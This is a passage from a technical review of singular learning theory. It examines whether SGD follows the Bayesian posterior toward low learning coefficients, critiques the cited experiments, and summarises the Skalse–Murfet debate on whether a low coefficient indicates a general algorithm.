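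The experiment supports a general link between SGD and volume in parameter space but does not test the role of λ. In the Gaussian-process limit, the network's features do not adapt to the data, so there are no separate solutions with different learning coefficients, as in the kernel models of in-context regression. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so two algorithms that differ only on unusual inputs would count as one function.

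### Diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to extend the comparison to singular minima. They model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, in which the low-loss settings are the pores. A random walk in open space moves a distance proportional to the square root of time, so it takes four times as many steps to get twice as far. In a porous medium the distance grows more slowly, as t^(1/d) with d above 2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker set

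d = 2λ/dₛ,

where dₛ, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly the walk reaches new volume. At d = 4, getting twice as far takes 16 times as many steps.

Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a long-run distribution proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where L is the training loss. The diffusion coefficient D depends on λ, dₛ and the length scale ξ over which they average the motion. With m examples, this is a tempered distribution, the likelihood raised to the power 1/(mD). Each region thus has its own effective temperature, which depends on how easily SGD can move within it.

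The derivation has two weak points. First, its formula compares parameter settings within one region, whereas the free-energy formula predicts the odds between regions with different λ. Second, the derivation replaces SGD's uneven noise with noise of equal strength in all directions. The proof justifying this approximation shows only that both kinds of noise shrink to zero as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows, which is true of noise of any shape.

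To test the model, the researchers tracked how far the weights of three small language models and three image networks moved late in training. Power laws fitted the distances closely, with R² of at least 0.98. But they calculated dₛ from the fitted exponent and the estimated λ, so the equation d = 2λ/dₛ was bound to hold. Their prediction that dₛ never exceeds λ therefore amounts only to a prediction that the weights move no faster than an ordinary random walk. The weights of the image network ResNet18 had practically stopped moving. Their exponent was 0.004, which means that a thousandfold increase in steps adds about 3% to the distance.

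In a second experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a small ReLU network from 500 random starting points to separate two interleaved half-moons of data points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of a posterior sample drawn with SGLD. SGD favoured one cluster more than the SGLD sample did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero is a perfect match).

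The match is weaker evidence than it appears from this number. The researchers chose ξ by comparing how well the theoretical distribution fit the observed one at different values. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC. Sampling from there is unlikely to reveal the most important kind of mismatch, a region that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches.

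### Why noise can lower the learning coefficient

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the clearest mechanism by which noisy training could reach solutions with lower λ. The starting point is the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is a training loss with minimum zero, B is Brownian motion, which supplies random kicks of equal strength in all directions, and 1/β plays the part of the learning rate. As β grows, the particle X can hardly leave the set where V = 0. Larsson asks how it moves within that set.

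Swapping the axes in the first section's example of unequal LLCs gives V = x₁⁴x₂². Here λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis away from the origin, and 1/4 on the x₂-axis, including the origin.

Suppose the particle starts at (a, 0). It moves rapidly back and forth across the valley, in the x₂ direction, and slowly along it. While x₁ stays near a, the value of x₂ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean square 1/(2βa⁴). The slope along the valley is ∂V/∂x₁ = 4a³x₂², so the average drift along the valley is

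−β · 4a³ · 1/(2βa⁴) = −2/a.

The β cancels, so the pull remains however small the learning rate is. The motion along the axis is approximately

dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB₁.

The drift arises because the valley's width grows as 1/a² towards the origin, and random motion carries the particle towards the wide end. Its strength is 2 at x₁ = 1 and 20 at x₁ = 0.1. From x₁ = 1, the particle takes 0.5 units of time on average to reach the origin. One unit is 1/η² steps at learning rate η, so this takes about 5,000 steps at η = 0.01. Without the drift, the particle would still reach the origin eventually, but the average time would be infinite.

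On the x₂-axis, the same calculation gives a drift of −1/(2x₂), which also points to the origin but is only a quarter as strong as the drift on the x₁-axis at the same distance. Noise can overcome this weaker drift, so the particle repeatedly leaves the origin along the x₂-axis and returns. The drift on the x₁-axis is too strong for the particle to leave the origin in that direction, so it stays on the x₂-axis, where λ = 1/4. The motions along the x₁-axis and x₂-axis are Bessel processes of dimension −1 and 1/2 respectively, and a Bessel process stops at zero when its dimension is zero or negative.

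For the cross x₁²x₂², the particle moves along its axis until it reaches the origin and stays there. The learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on both axes, including the origin, but the multiplicity is higher at the origin.

Larsson's general theorem divides the zero-loss set into pieces on which λ and m are constant. The integrals of ∇f·∇g exp(−βV), for suitable test functions f and g, characterize the particle's motion. Larsson proves that each integral, multiplied by β^λ (log β)^(1−m), converges to a similar integral over one piece. The free-energy formula comes from the same factor, with n in place of β. The limit describes random motion within the piece. Any boundary point of the piece inside the region under study belongs to another piece, with a lower λ or with the same λ and a higher m. This suggests that the particle moves through increasingly singular pieces until it reaches the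 most singular one accessible at zero loss.

A Langevin particle's long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, so its eventual preference for low λ is no surprise. Larsson's analysis adds a local route to such solutions that crosses no barrier. The result has several limits, however:

- Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, but does not prove that the particle's path converges to it, or that the motions on separate pieces join into one process.
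- The noise must be equal in all directions and the learning rate must approach zero.
- The loss must be analytic, which excludes many networks with ReLU units.
- V is the training loss on a fixed dataset, whereas the free-energy formula uses the population loss and lets the number of examples grow.

The mechanism also applies only to solutions joined by a path of equal loss. It cannot explain a move from pentagon to hexagon, or from ridge regression to dMMSE, because the loss changes in both. Grokking is a better candidate because the estimated LLC falls while the training loss is already near zero.

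Larsson shows that weight decay also adds a drift of −γx along the zero-loss set. If the training program uses a decay strength κ, then γ = κ/η in Larsson's units of time. With κ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the decay pulls with strength 10 at x₁ = 1, five times as strongly as the widening valley. A network could therefore move towards lower λ mainly because of weight decay.

### Flat minima and the shape of the noise

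An earlier paper, *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), describes a similar drift towards flat minima. Its theory covers SGD near a smooth set of minima. It allows any noise covariance but requires the Hessian to have the same rank at every point of the set. Over about 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, SGD moves along the set in a way that depends on both the loss and the noise. If the noise comes from random errors added to the training labels, SGD drifts towards a smaller Hessian trace, which means lower total curvature.

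This drift can improve generalization considerably. Li, Wang and Arora consider linear regression in d dimensions where only k weights are nonzero, and write each weight as u² − v². SGD with label noise needs on the order of k log d examples, while gradient descent without noise, from a large starting point, needs on the order of d. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, that is about 92 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants. A weight is zero when u = v or u = −v. These two lines cross at the origin, so here too the simple solutions are close to singular points.

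For Larsson's example, the two theories describe the same force on the x₁-axis away from the origin if the noise is equal in all directions. The force comes from the curvature across the valley, 2x₁⁴, which falls to zero at the origin. Differences in λ cannot cause it, because λ = 1/2 at every point on the axis except the origin. The particle reaches a lower λ by moving towards flatter points. The rank of the Hessian changes at the origin, so the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora no longer applies, and Larsson's analysis is needed to describe what follows.

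Label noise changes the outcome because its strength across the valley shrinks along with the curvature. The mean square of x₂ is therefore η/2 at every point on the axis. In the same units of time as before, the average drift becomes −2x₁³, which weakens towards the origin. A particle that starts at x₁ = 1 is at 0.45 after one unit and at 0.05 after 100 units. It never reaches the origin, so it never moves onto the x₂-axis. Larsson lists this type of noise as an important case that the new method does not cover.

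Without label errors, SGD may not drift at all. If a network fits every example with zero squared error, every example's gradient is zero and training stops. The direction of the drift in these theories supports the Bayesian prediction, but whether SGD reaches the solution with lower λ depends on the details of its noise.

### Transition times

If free energy controlled training, it might also predict how long a transition takes. To test the exponential law borrowed from chemistry, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each modular-addition network before and after it grokked, combined each estimate with the loss to get a free energy, and plotted the change in free energy against the logarithm of the waiting time.

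Lakkapragada counts the negative slope of the fitted line as agreement with the prediction, but the slope's meaning is unclear. The paper defines the free energy difference as the earlier value minus the later one, yet also states that this difference is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when the network generalizes. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok may also have distorted the fit, because some of them might have generalized with more training.

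In the inconclusive autoencoder test, Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method but downwards with a simpler one that didn't use smoothing. Neither test measured the barriers between solutions, so the results are weak evidence for or against a link between free energy and training.

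### Mismatches in the five cases

The earlier cases are stronger evidence that SGD does not simply follow the posterior. The autoencoder stayed at the pentagon when the posterior strongly favoured the hexagon. The two small transformers went through stages in which the loss and the LLC both fell. Training on in-context regression did not switch to the memorizing solution when task diversity was above a threshold. Networks learning modular addition memorized first, although the posterior odds were the same throughout training. In bracket matching, changing only the order of the examples could change which rule a network followed.

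Barriers or slow movement could explain several of these. The most informative results come from interventions that change the outcome but not the posterior, as when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one circuit. Even these results are compatible with a weaker theory in which SGD tends towards the lowest λ it can reach from its starting point, but we can't predict an outcome from that theory until we know what SGD can reach.

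The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues also has a gap in its definitions. It compares the λ of the solution that SGD leaves with the λ of the one it moves to, but the LLC is only defined at a local minimum, and many plateaus in training are near saddles, where the loss still falls in some directions. Researchers who estimate the LLC during training get around this by treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, as Hitchcock and colleagues describe. The resulting estimate describes the network's current position but does not explain why SGD moves to the next one.

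Levine proposes closing the gap first in deep linear networks, which learn the components of their target one at a time, usually the largest first. Each plateau in the loss is near a saddle where some components are still missing. One candidate for λ at a saddle is the exponent with which a volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. The volume is that of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Levine asks whether a suitable measure of this kind rises as the loss falls.

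This candidate cannot keep rising, so a Bayesian account of these plateaus needs a different measure. Any path from a point with lower loss than the saddle to a point with higher loss includes a stretch where the loss is within ε of the saddle's, and the length of that stretch is at least proportional to ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, however many components the network has learned. For a network with two weights and loss (s − uv)²/2, where s is positive, the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle u = v = 0 to 1/2 at the minima.

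### What a decisive comparison would measure

A direct test needs a network that is small enough for posterior sampling and has two solutions with equal loss and known values of λ. The solutions should agree on every input from the data distribution, because otherwise sampling noise can outweigh the difference in λ. Researchers would then train about 1,000 networks at each of several dataset sizes and count how many end at each solution.

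The formula predicts that each doubling of the data should multiply the odds of the simpler solution by 2^Δλ. The unknown constants cancel when we compare the odds at two dataset sizes. With Δλ = 1.5, the simpler solution's share of the counts should rise from 50% at 100 examples to 74% at 200 and 89% at 400. If SGD favoured the simpler solution by the same margin at every dataset size, the λ log n term would not explain that preference.

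Running a Langevin sampler from the same starting points as SGD, for the same number of steps, would help locate the cause of any mismatch between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. If these short runs ended at the same solutions as SGD, the likely cause would be barriers or lack of time. If they matched the posterior instead, the likely cause would be the shape of SGD's noise.

The learning rate could separate the possible causes of a delayed transition. With the batch size fixed, the theories predict different waiting times:

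| Cause of the transition | Steps needed | Effect of halving η |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of strength κ | proportional to 1/(ηκ) | doubles the wait |
| Noise-driven drift at zero loss | proportional to 1/η² | quadruples the wait |
| Crossing a barrier | grows as exp(c/η) | roughly squares the wait |

Here c is a constant that depends on the barrier. If a transition took 10,000 steps, halving the learning rate would lengthen it to 20,000 steps under weight decay, 40,000 under noise-driven drift and around 100 million for a barrier crossing. The learning-rate experiment by Cullen and colleagues can't distinguish these patterns, because it measured an average accuracy gap. Counting the steps between fitting the training pairs and generalizing would show which pattern the delay follows.

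## Does a low learning coefficient mean a general algorithm?

Even if SGD favoured solutions with low learning coefficients as strongly as the posterior does, those solutions might not be general algorithms and could fail on inputs unlike those in training. The main reason to expect a low coefficient to indicate a general algorithm is Watanabe's formula for the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction, λ/n, by which a lower λ means a smaller error on new data.

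### What λ/n measures

With 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.005 when λ = 50 and 0.05 when λ = 500. This result is closely related to the free-energy formula. The free energy after n examples equals the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each example from the ones before it, so the expected loss on the next example is the expected growth in free energy when n increases by one. On average, the term nLₙ(w\*) grows by L(w\*), the lowest possible loss, and λ log n grows by λ log((n + 1)/n), which is about λ/n. The complexity penalty, λ log n, is thus the excess loss the learner has accumulated so far.

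Among solutions that match the truth exactly, the posterior favours those with the lowest λ. Levine points out that, according to the formula, these solutions also generalize best.

However, "generalizing" here means only having low average error on new examples from the training distribution. Every solution that matches the truth has zero excess loss at its minimum. The error λ/n comes from nearby parameter settings that the data have not yet ruled out, so a lower λ means that the remaining uncertainty about the parameters adds less to this average error.

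### Description length

A second argument is that a low λ corresponds to a short description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender transmits a parameter setting to limited precision, then the data, encoded using that network's predictions. Higher precision lengthens the first message and shortens the second. Their combined length is shortest when the parameters are precise enough to keep the excess loss to order 1/n, which takes about λ log n units of information.

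The paper proves that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded amount. The ideal is the length achievable by knowing the true distribution. For 10,000 examples, λ log n is about 660 bits when λ = 50 and 6,600 bits when λ = 500. This difference agrees with the intuition that a network that has learned a rule needs less precise weights than one that has memorized a long list of answers.

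The paper also argues that rounding each of d weights to a grid, while keeping the excess loss below ε, takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. This step is weaker because it compares only the volumes of a grid cell and the low-loss region, and the cell may have the wrong shape to fit inside. For two weights between −1 and 1, the loss w₁², and ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 6.6 bits per weight. But w₁ needs 13.3 bits, so a grid with the same spacing for both weights uses 13.3 bits on each. A scheme can reach the formula's total of 13.3 bits only if it uses none on w₂.

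In the Pythia language models, the number of rounding levels needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5 increased with the estimated LLC. The relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 after the researchers left out some checkpoints. But at that tolerance the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, less than any real rounding scheme uses, so the agreement does not test the formula itself. Both quantities also rose during training, and many other quantities that do so would show a similar correlation. The better-trained checkpoints had higher LLCs and were harder to compress, so within a single run a low LLC mostly meant that the model had learned less.

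### Programs as parameter settings

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gives the word "algorithm" an exact meaning. It considers a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Each time the machine reads an entry, it misreads it with some probability. These probabilities are the parameters of a statistical model, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero. The learning coefficient at that point depends on how misreadings affect the output.

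An earlier paper, *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), connects λ to program length. It allows programs up to N symbols and M internal states, and proves that λ ≤ (M + N)c/2, where c is the smallest product of symbols and states that a correct program needs. With M = N = 10 and c = 6, the bound is 60, while half the number of parameters is 1,000. A short correct program therefore guarantees a low λ for the task. The theorem does not show that a low λ implies a short correct program, because it gives no lower bound on λ for tasks that only long programs can solve.

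Murfet and Troiani show that a program's tolerance of errors, as well as its length, matters for λ. If misreadings can be of d kinds and a program still gives the right output after any C of them, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With 30 kinds of error, the bound is 15 for a program with no protection, 7.5 for one that tolerates any single error and 5 for one that tolerates any two. Such protection usually takes extra instructions, so a longer program can have the lower bound. The result covers only the chosen kinds of error, and Murfet and Troiani treat errors in the correcting mechanism as a further problem.

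Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients, and the posterior can give more probability to one of them. This is good evidence that λ reflects how a solution works as well as what it outputs. It does not show that λ is related to how general a solution is, because Murfet and Troiani count a program as correct if it gives the right answers on a finite list of inputs, whatever it does on other inputs.

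Their worked example is a program that accepts any string containing the letter A. When they run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, only four of the 30 directions in parameter space change the loss to second order. Some instructions never affect the result on such short strings. Changing them does not change the loss, so they add nothing to λ, even if they are essential for longer strings.

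### Where the inference fails

The same limitation applies to neural networks. An input that the data distribution never produces does not affect the population loss, λ, or λ/n. In the bracket experiment, the string `())(` has zero probability in training, so no property of the loss determines the right answer for it. Most networks in that experiment learned the less general rule.

In-context regression is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. When the list of tasks was short, the memorizing solution had a lower estimated LLC than ridge regression and a lower loss on new sequences built from those tasks. It therefore generalizes better by the standard of Watanabe's theorem, which doesn't cover performance on new tasks.

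**Constant answers.** A low λ may also mean that a network has learned nothing. Consider a ReLU classifier for ten equally common classes whose hidden units are all dead. It gives every input the same probabilities, and only its ten output biases affect the loss. Adding the same number to all ten changes nothing, which leaves nine effective parameters and λ = 9/2. A trained network with a loss of 0.01 might have λ = 500, but the constant network's loss is log 10, or about 2.3. The two leading terms of the free energy give the trained network the higher posterior probability once there are more than about 1,600 examples. Comparing λ alone is therefore informative only when the solutions have nearly equal losses.

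Clift and colleagues' estimates for the letter-A task suggest that a sensible rule can come close to this case. The estimated λ was between 6.5 and 8.1 for random strings of up to seven letters, and between 3.2 and 3.4 for strings of up to ten. The estimates are noisy, but λ probably fell because a long random string almost always contains an A, so a program that accepts every string is nearly always right. The task's rule was the same for both sets of strings, but the set with fewer informative examples gave the lower coefficient.

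Among networks that solved the same modular addition task, wider ones had higher estimated LLCs, so a single threshold cannot separate general solutions from others across architectures. Murfet and Troiani describe an extreme case, in which a universal machine is built to recognize part of a program and look up its result in a table. The geometry would then no longer reflect that part's internal structure.

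Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on the choice of machine, but changing the machine changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all outputs. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable guarantee for the learning coefficient, and say it is unclear what one would look like.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to classify handwritten digits from 50,000 images, while a polynomial with as many coefficients would normally do badly on new data. The network could also have fitted the training images while misclassifying the test images. An explanation of generalization has to show why training so often finds a function that classifies both correctly.

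According to Skalse, the answer must lie in the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the data equally well. For a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over parameters and from the parameter–function map, which determines the function each parameter setting computes. Singular learning theory's general theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, so they can't show that the functions a neural network favours are ones that people would consider simple, or that suit real problems. The guarantee of low expected error is relative to assumptions built into the learner.

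Skalse illustrates this with a 15-parameter model of polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1, so the constant function 1 and every power of x fit the data. Skalse considers the constant the simplest choice but says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because its parameters can vary in more directions without changing the function.

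The example does not work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero. A nonzero coefficient restricts one direction in parameter space, while a zero coefficient gives an excess loss that is a product of squares, as in the cross w₁²w₂², which also has exponent 1/2. Both the constant and x⁴ therefore have λ = 5/2. The constant has a slight advantage because its multiplicity is 11, compared with 7 for x⁴. If x = 1 is the only possible input, λ is 1/2 at every solution and does not distinguish between them.

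Skalse's original illustration fails, but the general criticism stands, as the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 + u³)x⁴ shows. The model gives the zero function at u = −1, where the excess loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. It gives x⁴ at u = 0, where the excess loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ = 1/6. By the theory's measure, x⁴ is therefore simpler than the zero function, purely because of how the model uses its parameter.

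Skalse also objects to the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data. Classical learning theory already shows that, with enough data, a learner that minimizes training loss over a sufficiently limited class of functions comes close to the best function in the class. The puzzle is why networks generalize from datasets that are small relative to what the networks can express.

Skalse proposes explaining generalization without λ, using two claims. The first is that a randomly chosen parameter setting is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. The second is that training behaves roughly like drawing at random from the settings that fit the data, as Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggest. Skalse argues that if both claims are true, singular learning theory is not needed to explain generalization.

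### The replies

Daniel Murfet's reply to Skalse separates two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, the theorem's other conditions and the difference between SGD and Bayesian inference. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about. Murfet agrees that the theory is far from explaining that, and Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism.

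Murfet still sees progress on the second part. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the probabilities given to the data vary across the posterior. The question of why networks generalize then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are small for natural data. This is a real reduction, because it replaces a vague question with three quantities that researchers can study, but it is not yet an answer.

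Murfet also distinguishes λ from Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from nothing, while λ measures the information needed to make an almost correct parameter setting more accurate. A model could require less information for that refinement near x² than near zero, even if people find zero simpler.

Another reply, probably by Jesse Hoogland, calls the polynomial model pathological because its parameters have much the same freedom everywhere. In a ReLU network with one input, the function is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can move without changing the function. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves more parameters free, which links degeneracy to simplicity. The polynomial model lacks this link. The equal values of λ calculated above are consistent with the reply's criticism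 of that model.

In a related argument from the same discussion, a network with four hidden units learns from data generated by a network with three. The spare unit creates extra degeneracy, an advantage that would disappear if the data had come from a network with four units. Skalse answers that this argument assumes the world resembles a small network. That assumption may well be reasonable, but it comes from outside the theory.

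Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. Another commenter shows that any model with a short description gives each complex function only a small share of its parameter space. The bound on that share is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Because the bound also applies to ordinary polynomial models, it cannot explain why neural networks generalize better than polynomials. Good architectures must differ from others in which simple functions get a large share, and a general bound does not determine that.

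In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré sees less of a conflict. He writes that Skalse's alternative is also a study of how singular models learn, and that someone could investigate whether it gives bounds on λ.

The replies do not settle the infinite-data objection. One cites the free-energy formula's success at small sample sizes in the autoencoder and treats its accuracy elsewhere as an empirical question. But *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the formula's error at finite n could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The autoencoder had 18 parameters, so the formula's success there is little evidence about its error in a large network.

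By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the substance. Skalse expects low λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks, and Murfet accepts that some introductions to the theory made it seem to explain more than it does. Hoogland, for example, connected complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization with double arrows in an introductory essay. The broad claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalize also appears in the published summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

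Skalse's criticism shows that any link between λ and simple functions must come from facts about neural networks. The replies identify some plausible ones, such as spare units and invisible joints, but do not show that they dominate in large trained networks.

Murfet was equally cautious the following year, saying in an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that nobody had established the connection between Bayesian generalization error and the test error of networks trained by SGD. Murfet expects predictions from λ to be more reliable when training could take either of two similar next steps than when the competing solutions are far apart in parameter space. On this view, the theory is least reliable for predicting which of two very different algorithms a network will learn.

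### One compact algorithm or many heuristics

A network could solve a task with one algorithm that covers every case, or with many shallow heuristics that each handle one pattern. If both fit the data equally well, which one the theory predicts depends on how many patterns the data contain.

Murfet and Troiani's analysis of programs suggests how to measure the complexity of the heuristics. When a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate instructions, then to second order, errors in one set don't interact with errors in the other. If the separation is complete, the excess loss is a sum of independent parts, so their learning coefficients add.

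Suppose that a compact algorithm has 200 effective parameters, so λ = 100, and that each heuristic handles one pattern and has ten effective parameters, which adds 5 to λ. For 12 patterns, the heuristics have a total λ of 60, so they have a higher posterior probability than the algorithm. Their λ equals the algorithm's at 20 patterns and reaches 250 at 50 patterns, where the algorithm has the higher posterior probability. In-context regression had the same structure, with memorized tasks in place of heuristics.

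The frequency of the patterns matters too. Suppose a heuristic reduces the loss by 1 on a fraction q of inputs and has no effect on the rest. It lowers the free energy only if nq exceeds 5 log n, which means q must be above about 0.5% with 10,000 examples but only about 0.007% with a million. As n grows, heuristics for rarer patterns also lower the free energy, so the total λ of the collection rises while the algorithm's stays at 100. Data with a long tail of rare patterns should therefore favour the algorithm eventually. But if the data contain only 12 patterns, more examples strengthen the preference for heuristics.

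Redundancy between heuristics can lower the learning coefficient, λ. Let a and b be the errors in two heuristics. If each handles different inputs, the excess loss is a² + b² and λ = 1. If either one is enough to give the right answer, a loss of the form a²b² is more appropriate, and λ = 1/2, the same as for a single heuristic. A large collection of overlapping heuristics could therefore have a much lower λ than its size suggests. The learning coefficient reflects how many independent constraints the data place on the parameters, and there may be few of these even in a solution that people would call messy.

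A compact algorithm can also be the wrong one. Both bracket rules are short, and counting brackets is arguably shorter. Even where the data are varied enough to make heuristics complex, the posterior may concentrate on a compact rule that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

No published study seems to have compared λ for a compact algorithm and a set of heuristics that fit the same data equally well in the same network. The closest measurements come from attention heads and modular addition. Induction heads had lower LLCs than heads that memorized phrases, but the two kinds of head do different jobs within one network. In modular addition, a random table had a higher LLC than a regular one, but the two tables are different tasks.

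Researchers could probably measure this directly in a small network. They could write both solutions into the weights by hand, train each briefly to a minimum, and check that each still uses its original method and that the losses match closely. They could then estimate both LLCs and repeat the process on data with different numbers of patterns, keeping the sampler settings the same throughout. If the simple count is right, the heuristics should have the lower LLC when there are few patterns, and the order should reverse near the point where the two solutions have the same number of effective parameters. Repeating the experiment with overlapping heuristics would show how far redundancy moves that point.
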